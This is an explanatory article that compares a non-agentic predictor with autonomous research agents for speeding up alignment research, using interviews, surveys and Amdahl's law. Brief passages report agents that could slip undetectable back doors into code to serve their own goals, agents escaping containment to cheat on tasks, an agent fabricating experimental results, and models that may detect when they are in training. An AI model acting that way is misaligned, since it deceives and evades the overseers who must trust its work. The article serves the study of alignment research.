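# How fast alignment research can go with question-answering predictors and with autonomous research agents

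## Two ways of using AI to do alignment research

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The field exists because developers train modern AI systems on data instead of programming them line by line, and training can leave a system with tendencies nobody chose. Researchers mostly use the methods of computer science. They run experiments on models, do some mathematics, and debate proposals at length.

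Several researchers want to give part of alignment research to AI, but they disagree about which part. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025, proposes a predictor. This is an AI that answers queries with probabilities or explanations, takes no actions and keeps no memory between queries. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wants research agents that propose ideas, write and run code, read the results and choose the next step without waiting for a person. How fast research could go under either plan depends on which of a researcher's tasks the AI takes over.

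### One research cycle

A study on LawZero's research page is a fair example of experimental alignment research. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues hypothesized that a language model detects when someone tampers with its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes text. To test this, they chose models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from three families (Llama, Olmo and Qwen). At a chosen sentence, they either masked some activations, which imitates a training technique called dropout, or added random noise. They then asked the model a multiple-choice question, such as which of the previous sentences they had disturbed.

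Once the experiment is designed, somebody has to write code that intervenes in the network at the right sentence, run it on every model, fix what breaks, wait for the other runs to finish and analyse the results. All the models could detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples in the prompt to tell dropout from noise. One of them, Qwen3-32B, could also name the type of disturbance without examples, and its accuracy rose as the disturbance grew stronger. When the researchers swapped the labels in the examples, its accuracy fell, which suggests that the model already linked the right name to the right effect. Developers have used dropout during training, so the next round of research could test the hypothesis that a model that recognises dropout might be able to work out that it is in training.

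Conceptual research follows the same pattern, but the test is a search for counterexamples. For example, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the well-known problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021, which is how to ensure that a model's answers reflect what it internally represents as true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system must state the intermediate claims behind a prediction in ordinary language, and training penalises it when the probabilities of those claims are inconsistent. They then look for a counterexample and find that a belief the model cannot put into words would escape this requirement, so they consider the problem only partly solved. This kind of search needs no computing power, but it produces no score to show whether it was thorough.

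Researchers have said in interviews that these steps take very different amounts of time, so an AI that speeds up only one of them may save a lot of time or hardly any.

### The predictor

Bengio calls his predictor the Scientist AI. At its simplest, it takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. An alignment researcher might enter "Qwen3-32B will name the disturbance correctly even if we swap the labels", with a description of the set-up as context. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, a component called the Explainer can also supply the claims the probability is based on.

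*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) describes a research cycle built around such a system. The Scientist AI starts with observed data and keeps a probability distribution over theories that could explain it. It uses this distribution to sample experiments that would help tell the theories apart. People perform or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

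An experiment counts as informative if its result is likely to reduce the uncertainty over theories. The usual measure is the information gain,

IG(e) = H(T) − E[H(T | result of e)],

where H(T) is the entropy of the distribution over theories (its uncertainty, in bits) and E averages over the results that experiment e might give. Take the label-swapping test, and suppose that two theories start out equally likely, which makes one bit of uncertainty. Either the model already associates the word "dropout" with the effect of dropout, or it merely copies whatever labels the prompt teaches. If swapped labels lower its accuracy with probability 0.9 when the association exists and 0.1 when it does not, the test removes about 0.53 bits on average. A repeat with the correct labels would remove almost nothing, because both theories predict good accuracy.

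Nobody can list all possible experiments and compute the information gain of each, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator that is more likely to sample experiments with a higher gain. It trains on imagined results. The current version of the generator suggests an experiment, and the Scientist AI draws a theory from its distribution, then an outcome that would be plausible if the theory were true. Comparing the probability of that outcome with and without the theory gives one noisy estimate of the gain. A separate network learns from many such estimates, so the generator doesn't have to work through every combination of theory and outcome. This all happens on a computer, and people still have to run the real experiments.

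The design also restricts the system's memory. Each query goes to what Bengio and colleagues call a "fresh instance", and two identical queries get identical answers. They note that anyone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query, so that it updates its knowledge from call to call. They avoid this for safety reasons, at least where they want the system to stay non-agentic.

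Research results can still reach the predictor, but someone has to retrain it or add them to a query by hand, which affects the speed of research. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of the predictor's answers to be used as training data only in a later training run, on an enlarged dataset. A person can also write yesterday's result into the context of today's query. A script that did this automatically, round after round, would turn the predictor into an agent in the way the 2025 paper describes.

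This plan has two versions, which save different amounts of work. In the strict version, people think of all the candidate experiments, describe each one to the predictor, and use its answers to choose among them. In Bengio's own version, the trained generator also proposes experiments, including some that no one on the team would have thought to ask about. In both versions, people write and run the code.

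### The research agent

A research agent goes through the cycle without a person between the steps. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist Really Discover Knowledge*, written for the British funding agency ARIA, describe systems that generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and repeat the cycle. To investigate the question about disturbed activations, such an agent would write the masking code, run it, read the error message, fix the code and run it again. It would then read the accuracy figures, perhaps think of swapping the labels, and run that test too. The agent uses what it learns at one step directly in the next, a recurrence that the Scientist AI lacks by design.

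The loop can be very quick on some tasks. In AutoResearch, a small system for improving the training of a language model, the agent edits a single file, trains for at most five minutes and checks one score, so it can complete about a dozen rounds an hour, day or night. Few alignment questions can be tested with such short runs and a single score.

Leike wants to build agents that can do this for alignment. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever set up a team at OpenAI whose stated goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which the company could then run on large amounts of computing power. He has spoken of getting thousands of years of work done in a week. Anthropic, which he joined in 2024, has since used research agents on an alignment problem and calls them automated alignment researchers (AARs).

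| Step | Predictor, strict case | Predictor with experiment generator | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hypotheses | People, with queries | Predictor samples theories | Agent |
| Choosing the experiment | People, with queries | Generator proposes, people decide | Agent |
| Writing and running code | People | People | Agent |
| Analysing the result | People, with queries | People, with queries | Agent |
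| Carrying it into the next round | People, or a new training run | People, or a new training run | Agent |

Bengio wants to keep people in the loop because AI agents may not be trustworthy. In 2025, he and his colleagues wrote that an untrusted agent helping to design future AI systems might fool its users into building something that serves the agent's own goals, for example by proposing code with back doors they cannot detect. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he pointed to recent incidents in which agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks.

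Leike's case for agents starts from the worry that people cannot keep up with or reliably supervise systems much more capable than themselves. The number of automated researchers can grow with computing power, unlike the number of human experts. He has also argued that checking alignment research is easier than producing it, and that a small staff could therefore oversee a lot of it. That last claim matters a great deal because the table omits the step of checking whether the agent's result is any good.

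### Where LawZero is heading

The two plans are less separate than the table suggests, because LawZero intends to build agentic extensions of its predictor, the Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement of 2 July, calls such extensions "precisely the directions of current research" at LawZero. It also lists research acceleration among the expected uses of the Scientist AI, which is meant to help researchers generate hypotheses and reason probabilistically in fields from medicine to AI safety.

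Bengio had already sketched the route in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 16 April 2026. The predictor would first serve as a guardrail, estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm. The next step is to build an agent from the predictor. One can ask the predictor how likely any possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A system that keeps asking such questions and acting on the answers has a policy, and is therefore an agent. Bengio expects a modified form of training to carry over the predictor's safety guarantees. In the more reserved July paper, Bengio and colleagues place any agency in separate, auditable code around the predictor and leave the safety case for agentic versions of that code to future work.

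If this succeeds, a Scientist AI could run experiments too, and much of the difference in speed between the plans would disappear, leaving the time needed to check each action. Such a system is still some way off. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale. In September, LawZero received 300 million Canadian dollars in backing for the next phase from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. According to the most recent dated plan, in Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* from November 2026, LawZero means to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail. Any figure for the speed of research with a Scientist AI is therefore a projection,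 whereas research agents are already in use and people can measure how fast they work.

### Three measures of speed

"Faster research" can mean at least three things. It can mean higher throughput, which is the number of sound research results that a given staff with given computing power finishes per month. It can mean less time per project, measured by the clock from start to result. It can also mean fewer human hours per finished project, including the hours spent checking.

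An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Five researchers have about 800 working hours a month between them. Suppose that they run 100 agents on 100 projects, each of which takes two months. The agents then finish 50 projects a month. If each result takes 40 hours to check, though, the staff can check only 20 a month, and the rest pile up. In general, throughput cannot exceed

min(N / T, H / h),

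where N is the number of projects under way at once, T the time per project, H the staff's hours per month and h the human hours per project. It will be lower still if some of the results turn out to be unsound.

If the same five people use a predictor instead, each works on one project at a time, and good advice about which experiments to skip shortens a project to one month, or 160 hours. Together they finish five projects a month. The agents finish four times as many, though each project takes twice as long. The agents' lead in throughput also depends on how long results take to check, and would disappear at 160 hours per result.

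Throughput matters more when the projects are independent, as with twenty unrelated questions. When each project needs the answer to the one before, the time each project takes matters more. A chain of six takes the agents a year, however many other projects they run at the same time, while the predictor's users finish it in six months.

Throughput and the time each project takes can also diverge when tests are slow and expensive. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can often verify a candidate immediately at negligible cost. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on mathematical and program search problems that were open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A laboratory with enough equipment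 could run many such tests in parallel and report a high throughput, even though each project still took months. Alignment research has problems of both kinds. It also has conceptual problems, such as eliciting latent knowledge, where a proposed solution may take a minute to generate but experts have to check it by thinking hard about what could go wrong.

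## How researchers spend their time: interviews and surveys

There is little data on how long researchers spend on each step of the research cycle. The best account from before research agents were widely used is *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) by David Owen of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Owen reports on one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers.

### Owen's eight interviews

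Owen looked for people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences or had similar experience, and who had worked on model architectures and algorithms, on improving models after training, or on building large models. He found them through their publications, professional contacts and referrals. Three worked or had recently worked at large AI companies, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Most of them worked on making models more capable. The closest any of them came to alignment was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

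Owen asked each participant to describe a typical day. The tasks they described form a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results, much like the study of disturbed activations. Creating hypotheses includes choosing a research direction and then planning particular experiments. Owen counts a lot of engineering as "designing experiments", such as writing a first working version of the code, making it efficient and debugging it. Running experiments means booking computing power and watching for failures. One participant kept a big spreadsheet of when each planned training job should run, while those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them. Seven participants also talked about studying other people's work, and six about communicating with colleagues.

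Six of the eight stressed that planning and hypotheses matter a great deal. One pointed out that a poor choice of topic at the start affects everything after it. Owen doesn't estimate how long planning takes, because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments, but he concludes from their descriptions that people spend little dedicated time on it. All eight said engineering and debugging can be very time-consuming. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging to implement UL2, a fairly complex method for training language models.

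Owen then showed them two test tasks for AI agents and asked how much of their time an AI that could do such tasks would save. One task was to replace a language model's attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to each other, with a "sparse" version that needs less computation, and to train and evaluate the result. Five participants thought an agent that could run well-defined experiments like this would speed up AI research significantly. One of them said it would automate 60% of their time, but this person had recently spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, so the example suited them unusually well. The other three expected little benefit, and one of them estimated it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

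The second task was to fix a bug in code for graphics processors. Six participants thought an agent that could do this would help meaningfully, though most didn't want to say how much time it would save. The one who gave a figure estimated that debugging takes up about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. This is a share of coding time, so it can't be compared directly with the 60%.

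Owen concludes that agents that could do both tasks might automate half of researchers' working hours, based on some participants' descriptions. The sceptics mostly disagreed about which part of engineering is hard. One said that errors with a clear message are the easy ones, and that an agent would be far more useful if it could find out why code that runs without errors gives mathematically wrong results. If such bugs take up most of the debugging time, an agent that passes Owen's tests would save much less than half of researchers' hours.

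### Why a share of hours can mislead

A figure like 60% is less reliable than it looks, even if the person who gave it was right about their own week. This makes it risky to put the figure straight into Amdahl's law, which converts the automated share of a job into a speed-up for the whole job.

One problem is that the tasks nest inside each other. Suppose that, in the study of disturbed activations, a model can't tell which sentence the researchers disturbed. They suspect their code adds the noise in the wrong place, so they try a much larger disturbance and look at what changes. They are debugging, but they are also forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment and interpreting its result. Owen notes that a bug or an unexpected result often starts a smaller research cycle inside the larger one, and sometimes turns out to bear on the main question. So an hour of "debugging" may consist largely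 of guessing at causes, which a predictor could help with, but people would still have to do the coding that may take up a good deal of an hour of "analysis".

The split also depends on who is interviewed. Owen writes in the full report that engineering was a core part of the work in most cases, but that more senior participants spent less time on it as they moved into management. His shorter summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), describes engineering as core in all cases, even for senior people. One participant said that people in AI who don't do engineering themselves almost always manage people who do, which may reconcile the two accounts. An agent that took over the engineering might therefore save a senior researcher few hours of coding but still change the job completely, because the researcher would supervise agents instead of junior colleagues.

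The time a task takes is also a poor guide to its value. Imagine a researcher who spends one week choosing a question and eleven weeks on experiments, and whose questions are worth asking only half the time. Advice that prevented the bad choices would double the useful output, although choosing takes only a twelfth of the time. One of Owen's participants said that automating a task could have a much larger or smaller effect than the hours spent on it suggest. This matters especially for the predictor, which is meant to help with steps that people describe as quick and important, and so would look almost useless if judged by a time log.

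### What people learn by writing the code

Two of Owen's participants doubted that researchers could hand over implementation without losing something. They said a researcher may need to know the details of how an experiment works to understand its result and think of the next hypothesis. One argued that writing the code yourself and "seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of doing good research in work nobody has done before. The researcher can keep track of those decisions and revisit them when something goes wrong.

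A third participant worried that if an agent tries a new architecture and reports that it failed, the researcher has to decide whether the architecture is bad or the agent made a mistake. A researcher who didn't write the code has a much worse chance of telling than one who did, and may have to read all of it first. All four participants who discussed reliability warned that researchers would have to inspect an unreliable AI's work, and that this could use up the time saved.

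Reports from people who have worked with newer tools give some support for this. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about using its Claude models. Some spent more time on tasks when Claude helped, because they had to clean up its code and work harder to understand code they hadn't written. Some worried that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code, while others said that Claude helped them learn and explore unfamiliar codebases.

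Senior researchers direct projects that junior colleagues implement, and they are generally assumed to understand the results without writing the code. But most of them wrote plenty of code earlier in their careers, and they can ask the junior colleague what a piece of code is for. One of Owen's participants said in 2024 that AI explanations of code were weaker than a human engineer's and less connected to the code's original purpose. These explanations may well have improved since.

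The argument is also much stronger for new kinds of experiment than for routine ones. Rerunning a finished test on a fourth family of models probably teaches a researcher little about the code. Neither Owen nor Anthropic measured how much understanding people lose by delegating, so it's hard to say how much of the supposed time saving would go to regaining it. With a predictor, people still write the code themselves, so they keep whatever they learn from writing it but save no time on that work.

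### Software developers

A much larger survey gives a lower figure for coding and debugging, about a fifth of the week. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) invited 6,000 randomly selected Microsoft developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024, and 484 completed the survey. Each reported the hours they had spent on sixteen activities over the last five workdays. Meetings and other communication took up about 12% of the time, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%.

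Definitions explain part of the gap between this and Owen's "half". Kumar and colleagues list refactoring (tidying up existing code), writing tests and setting up the development environment as separate activities, though an agent could do much of that work too. The developers also had to account for a whole week, including customer support and security compliance, whereas someone who says that an agent could do 60% of their work may be thinking mainly of their project. The week may not have been typical, since Microsoft was in the middle of a security push. Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, so the respondents may not be representative.

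Developers are an imperfect stand-in for researchers. None of the survey's sixteen activities is forming a hypothesis, running an experiment or interpreting a result. Developers also maintain products that customers depend on, while a researcher may throw code away after the experiment. The survey is more useful for showing how much of a working week goes to tasks that neither a predictor nor a research agent would obviously remove. The developers said they would ideally spend about 20% of their time coding, nearly twice what they managed, so the low figure may partly reflect how often other duties kept them from it.

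### Alignment researchers

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how alignment researchers spend their time. The closest is a questionnaire about research tools sent out in March 2022, some months before ChatGPT. In *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment*, the forum user jacquesthibs (2022) summarised the answers of 22 people, who estimated their own hours.

Coding and debugging took by far the most time for those who did programming or interpretability work. One person put this at 70–75% of their interpretability time. Another, who ran experiments in reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), estimated 50% for programming, 20% for reading and 15% for developing ideas, and thought the ideas probably had the most impact. These few figures for empirical alignment research look similar to the higher ones from Owen's interviews.

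Conceptual researchers described quite different weeks, in which they read papers and forum posts, wrote notes, tried to clear up confusions, worked on proofs and talked to colleagues. Among the published answers that mention no programming, one person spent 45% of their time writing and editing blog posts, another spent 20% staring into space and letting ideas come, and another spent 60% thinking alone. If execution means writing code, debugging it and running experiments, it takes up very little of such a week. The person who wrote blog posts was often working out the ideas while writing them, so writing doesn't count as conceptual execution either.

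An agent's ability to run experiments around the clock would do little for someone working on a problem like eliciting latent knowledge. They might gain more from help with reading or judging ideas. Several respondents complained that there were too many papers to keep up with, and one said their biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was any good. A predictor could help a lot with that, but only if it judged research ideas reliably, which is far from certain.

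Twenty-two volunteers gave these estimates over four years ago, so the percentages deserve little weight. But the difference between the two kinds of work is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate. A single figure for the share of alignment research that agents could automate would average together researchers who write code most of the day and others who hardly write any.

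### Since research agents came into use

Two of Owen's participants predicted in 2024 that within five years agents would be able to write and run experiments from a plain-language description, and it took less than two. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes tests in which three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, each went from an idea through experiments to a written paper. Such agents have probably changed how researchers spend their days, but hardly anyone has measured this, and apparently nobody has for alignment researchers.

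The best chance so far to measure how researchers spend their time was a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, how they divided their work time between activities and how much they used AI for each. METR has not published an analysis of the time split. Such an analysis would need care, because impossible time allocations were by far the most common fault in the data. METR flagged a response when the activities added up to at least 150% of the person's working time, even using the low end of each answer.

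Surveys of software engineers suggest that they don't simply spend the time agents save on thinking. For her master's research at the University of Auckland, Vella (2026, *The Middle Loop*) asked engineers about six tasks. They reported spending less time writing code, as expected, but also less on almost every other task, including design. Anthropic's employees reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing considerably more, with the smallest gains in design and planning. Anthropic couldn't tell from its data where the saved time went.

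The Anthropic survey also suggests a new reason why the share of time spent on a task is misleading. Employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. If debugging or building tools takes less effort and people therefore do more of it, it can take up the same share of their week even though an agent does most of the work. A researcher who still spends half the week on execution in 2026 may get far more of it done than in 2024.

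*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) is a pilot study in which language-model agents wrote multiple-choice exam questions. The project took about 80 hours of researcher time over ten days. Researchers spent 8 hours (10%) defining the question and the comparison, and another 10 hours collecting and formatting the data. Although the agents wrote all of the exam content, building and running the software pipeline took researchers about 42 hours (52.5%), much of it spent building scripts for the agents' work and fixing what went wrong. This is only one small project, and the hours are approximate.

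Agents' time is easier to record because their actions leave logs. All three agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* spent most of their time on experiments and almost none on revising their work. Their total times ranged from 4.1 hours for Kimi Code to 13.0 hours for Claude Code, but Kimi Code also fabricated results more often. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) breaks down the time of research agents that tried to improve AI systems. In six runs on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, waiting and getting submissions graded took up 76–91% of the elapsed time. So agents, like human researchers, spend most of their time on execution, though much of that time is spent waiting for a computer.

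The hours people spend on a project are hard to estimate, even when the agents' logs survive. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) estimates the human effort in a coding research project from 483 messages that people had sent to agents. The result was about 7, 24 or 60 hours under three sets of assumptions about how much of each reply the person read and how fast. The logs also miss much of the thinking and reading that people did elsewhere. In February 2026, METR (2026) similarly reported that, in its experiments with software developers, measurements of time per task were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

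Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies track their researchers' time with software that recognises what is on the screen. It would separate coding, designing experiments and interpreting results from newer activities such as instructing an agent and reviewing its output. A shift of hours towards the newer activities would be strong evidence that agents are taking over research work. As of March 2026, the software still had to be built and its privacy problems dealt with. Chan and colleagues also point out that time spent thinking about a problem away from the office would be hard to record, which would be a serious gap for conceptual alignment research.

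## How time savings add up: a model with numbers

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up for a whole research project, based on how long each step takes today and how much faster an AI would make that step. Researchers' estimates of their own time are too rough for a precise forecast, but the formula still helps identify which assumptions affect the result most.

### Amdahl's law

The law comes from an argument about computer hardware. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to build much faster computers by connecting many processors. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, objected that about 40% of the instructions in typical jobs were for "housekeeping", or managing data, which seemed to require running in sequence. He thought that special-purpose machines might halve this overhead but were unlikely to cut it to a third. Extra processors couldn't speed up the remaining overhead, so it would limit the machine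 to about five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

Amdahl's paper contains no equation, but the derivation is short. Suppose that a project takes 1 unit of time, and that an AI makes a share p of it s times faster. That part now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The project's speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast the AI gets, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on designing computer hardware with AI, gives the example of a tool that makes a fifth of the work 20 times faster. The whole job becomes 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast tool would raise this only to 1.25. If an AI speeds up several steps by different amounts, we can find the overall speed-up by dividing each step's share of the work by its own factor,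 adding up the results and taking the inverse of the total.

The law applies to both clock time and human hours, but each task's share of the total differs between the two. For example, an hour of model training while the researcher sleeps adds to clock time but not to human hours.

### An invented project

Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours planning a project, 30 writing code, 20 debugging, 10 analysing the results and 10 writing them up. They also wait 20 hours for experiments that run without supervision. The project takes 100 hours in total, including 80 hours of human work. These numbers are illustrative, but several experimental researchers have said they spend at least half their time coding and debugging.

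The table works through this project with five kinds of AI help:

- Case A is a predictor that makes planning and analysis five times faster.
- In case B, the predictor also writes code on request, which makes coding and debugging twice as fast.
- In case C, its forecasts also make half the experiments unnecessary, along with their coding, debugging and waiting.
- Case D is an agent that codes and debugs ten times faster than a person, while people do everything else.
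- In case E, a research agent does all 80 hours of work ten times faster, and people spend five hours setting the problem and checking the result.

| Hours | No AI | A: advice | B: advice and code | C: advice, code and fewer experiments | D: coding agent | E: research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Coding | 30 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Debugging | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
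| Waiting | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Analysis | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Writing up | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Setting the problem and checking | – | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| **Clock time** | **100** | **84** | **59** | **36.5** | **55** | **33** |
| **Human hours** | **80** | **64** | **39** | **26.5** | **30** | **5** |
| Projects per human hour (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 16 |

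Advice alone saves little time. Planning and analysis take up a fifth of the clock time and a quarter of the human hours, so making them five times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.19 in clock time and 1.25 in human hours. Even a predictor that did both instantly would save only another four hours. In case A, the researcher still spends nearly all their time coding, debugging and writing up.

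Writing code on request saves much more time, though it stretches the definition of a predictor. The system still only answers queries, so the researcher has to run the code and give the system any error message. The project now takes 59 hours, a third of which is waiting.

The predictor's forecasts save time differently, by letting researchers skip experiments, which removes both the coding and the waiting. If the predictor wrote no code but still halved the number of experiments, the project would take 39 human hours, the same as in case B, and ten fewer hours by the clock. But halving the experiments is a very generous assumption, and the arithmetic gives no evidence for it. If the forecasts removed only one experiment in ten, case C would take 54.5 hours by the clock and 36.5 human hours, which is barely better than having no forecasts. The accuracy of predictors' forecasts is therefore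 one of the most important things to test.

The coding agent in case D is much faster than the coding help in case B, yet the project takes almost as long by the clock. Even if the agent coded and debugged instantly, the project would still take 50 hours by the clock and 30 human hours. Case D also assumes that the researcher can understand the results without reading the code, which some of the researchers Owen interviewed doubted. If reading the code took nine hours, case D would take as many human hours as case B and longer by the clock.

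### Nearly the same time, far fewer human hours

The predictor in case C and the research agent in case E take nearly the same time per project, 36.5 and 33 hours. The agent does 80 hours of work in eight, but like a human researcher, it then has to wait 20 hours for its experiments. Making it 100 times faster than a person instead of ten would save another 7.2 hours of elapsed time but no human hours.

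Based on human hours alone, five researchers with 800 working hours a month between them would finish 10 projects a month without AI, about 30 with the predictor and 160 with research agents. The higher numbers are only possible with enough computing power, since 16 times as many projects of the same kind need 16 times as many experiments.

The clock times also understate the agent's lead, because the agent works overnight and people don't. If a researcher sets the problem between nine and ten on Monday morning, the agent finishes at two on Tuesday afternoon, and four hours of checking complete the project that evening. Case C needs 26.5 hours of human work, so at eight hours a day it lasts until Thursday even if all the waiting happens overnight.

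If an agent also used a predictor's forecasts to skip half of its experiments, the project would take 20.5 hours instead of 33. The project would still need five human hours, so the predictor would not raise throughput where checking is the limit, though it would help a lot where computing power is.

### How much checking agents can need

The five hours for setting the problem and checking are the least reliable number in the table. If this work takes h hours instead, case E takes 28 + h hours by the clock and h human hours. Once h exceeds 8.5, the agent's project takes longer by the clock than the predictor's in case C. Once h exceeds 26.5, it also uses more human hours.

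Unsound results have a similar effect. Suppose checking takes five hours and always catches a bad result, but only one agent project in five is sound. The staff then spend 25 hours per sound result, slightly less than the 26.5 in case C. So the agents could fail four times out of five and still keep up with people using the predictor, even if all of those people's results were sound. This requires checking to be reliable as well as quick. If people miss many of the failures, the number of finished projects is a poor measure of progress.

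*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives reasons to expect that a large project would need far more than five hours of attention. Liang treats a task as a series of small decisions. People have to specify the decisions that the agent can't guess, check its output, correct its mistakes and divide the work into suitable pieces. Liang assumes that the effort each of these takes grows in proportion to the size of the task, so a task twice as large needs twice the human effort. A better agent lowers the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task unless the agent can do the whole task unaided.

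Liang also ran simulations with invented agents. One of them can't guess what people want for 10% of the decisions. It gets 95% of the routine decisions and 30% of the novel ones right, and correcting a mistake takes people twice as much effort as specifying a decision. Human effort comes to 0.377 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a decision. If a person working alone also needed one unit per decision, the 80-hour project would still take about 30 human hours with this agent, which is more than in case C, and over half of that time would go to correcting mistakes. In another simulation, which leaves out the effort of correcting mistakes, an agent that can infer 99% of what people want needs 0.06 units of human effort per decision, or about five hours for the project.

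Liang chose these parameters rather than measuring them. The conversion into hours probably understates the time agents save, because writing code by hand takes longer than deciding what it should do. But the comparison suggests that the five-hour figure assumes a very good agent. That figure is more plausible where a computer can check the result, since Liang notes that automatic tests and formal proofs could remove most of the human checking. For frontier research without such tests, Liang expects people to keep both specifying and verifying the work.

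Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company as staff produced more code with Claude, and describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law. The agent in case E doesn't speed up checking either, so checking takes up a growing share of the total as everything else gets faster.

### Thousands of years of work in a week

Leike hopes for far more than case E. Asked in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) how fast AI might improve itself, he said that very rapid progress was reasonably likely. He thought a good way to keep up would be to have automated alignment researchers do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, with people doing the rest, and expected this to produce 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much research.

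After hearing the interview, Stephen McAleese used Amdahl's law to examine this claim in *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* A thousand years contain 52,000 weeks, so doing a thousand years of work in one week requires a 52,000-fold speed-up. Even if the AI did its part instantly, people could do no more than 1/52,000 of the original work. The AI would have to do about 99.998% of it, which McAleese considered very high.

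He also worked out a case he saw as more realistic, in which the AI writes whole papers with experiments and graphs. If a paper would take a person 100 hours to produce and one hour to read and evaluate, the speed-up is 100, or nearly two years of research a week. McAleese expected much less from AI systems below human level, perhaps a doubling of researchers' productivity.

The 99.998% figure, however, applies to a single researcher. A staff of 100 already does 100 weeks of work every week, so it would need to work only 520 times faster to do a thousand years of work in a week. The AI would then have to do about 99.8% of the work, which is close to what Leike had in mind. If AI did 99.9% of the work instantly, 100 people would do about 1,900 years of work a week. His numbers are therefore consistent, at least for a fairly large team.

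Doing a thousand years of research a week would leave people little time for each project. A staff of 100 has 4,000 working hours a week, or 240,000 minutes. Spread over 52,000 weeks of research, that comes to 4.6 minutes for each 40-hour week of work. A project like the one in the table, with 80 hours of work, would get about nine minutes of human attention, including the time to choose the question. If each project needed the five hours assumed in case E, the same staff could handle 800 projects a week, or about 31 years' worth of research. That would be an enormous gain, but only about 3% of a thousand years.

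In the same interview, Leike said that if AI did the work of millions of people, people couldn't look at all of it and give detailed feedback. He proposed having AI help with the checking. For example, one model could write code and another could point out a bug, which a person can confirm much more easily than find. He considers research easier to check than to produce, but he didn't claim that checking it was easy.

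With such help, checking no longer takes a fixed amount of time, and Amdahl's law applies to it as well. To cut people's time per project from five hours to nine minutes, AI assistants would have to make them over 30 times faster at setting problems and judging results. Or people could examine about one project in 30 properly and rely on AI to check the others. The speed of the research would then depend on how far they could trust those checks, because if a checker turned out to have missed a common kind of error, they would have to go back over thousands of projects.

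Choosing research questions could also become a bottleneck. Leike distinguished ordinary machine-learning work, such as implementing and running experiments, from deciding what to investigate in a field whose experts disagree about the most promising directions. He expected general progress in AI to automate the experiments, and thought alignment researchers should concentrate on automating the decisions. If agents could only implement experiments, a team would be roughly in case D, where each project still needs 30 human hours however fast the agents work.

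### Tasks change when they become cheap

The calculations so far assume that researchers do the same project with and without AI. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected to the same assumption in computing. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so Amdahl's formula capped the speed-up at about 200. They reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

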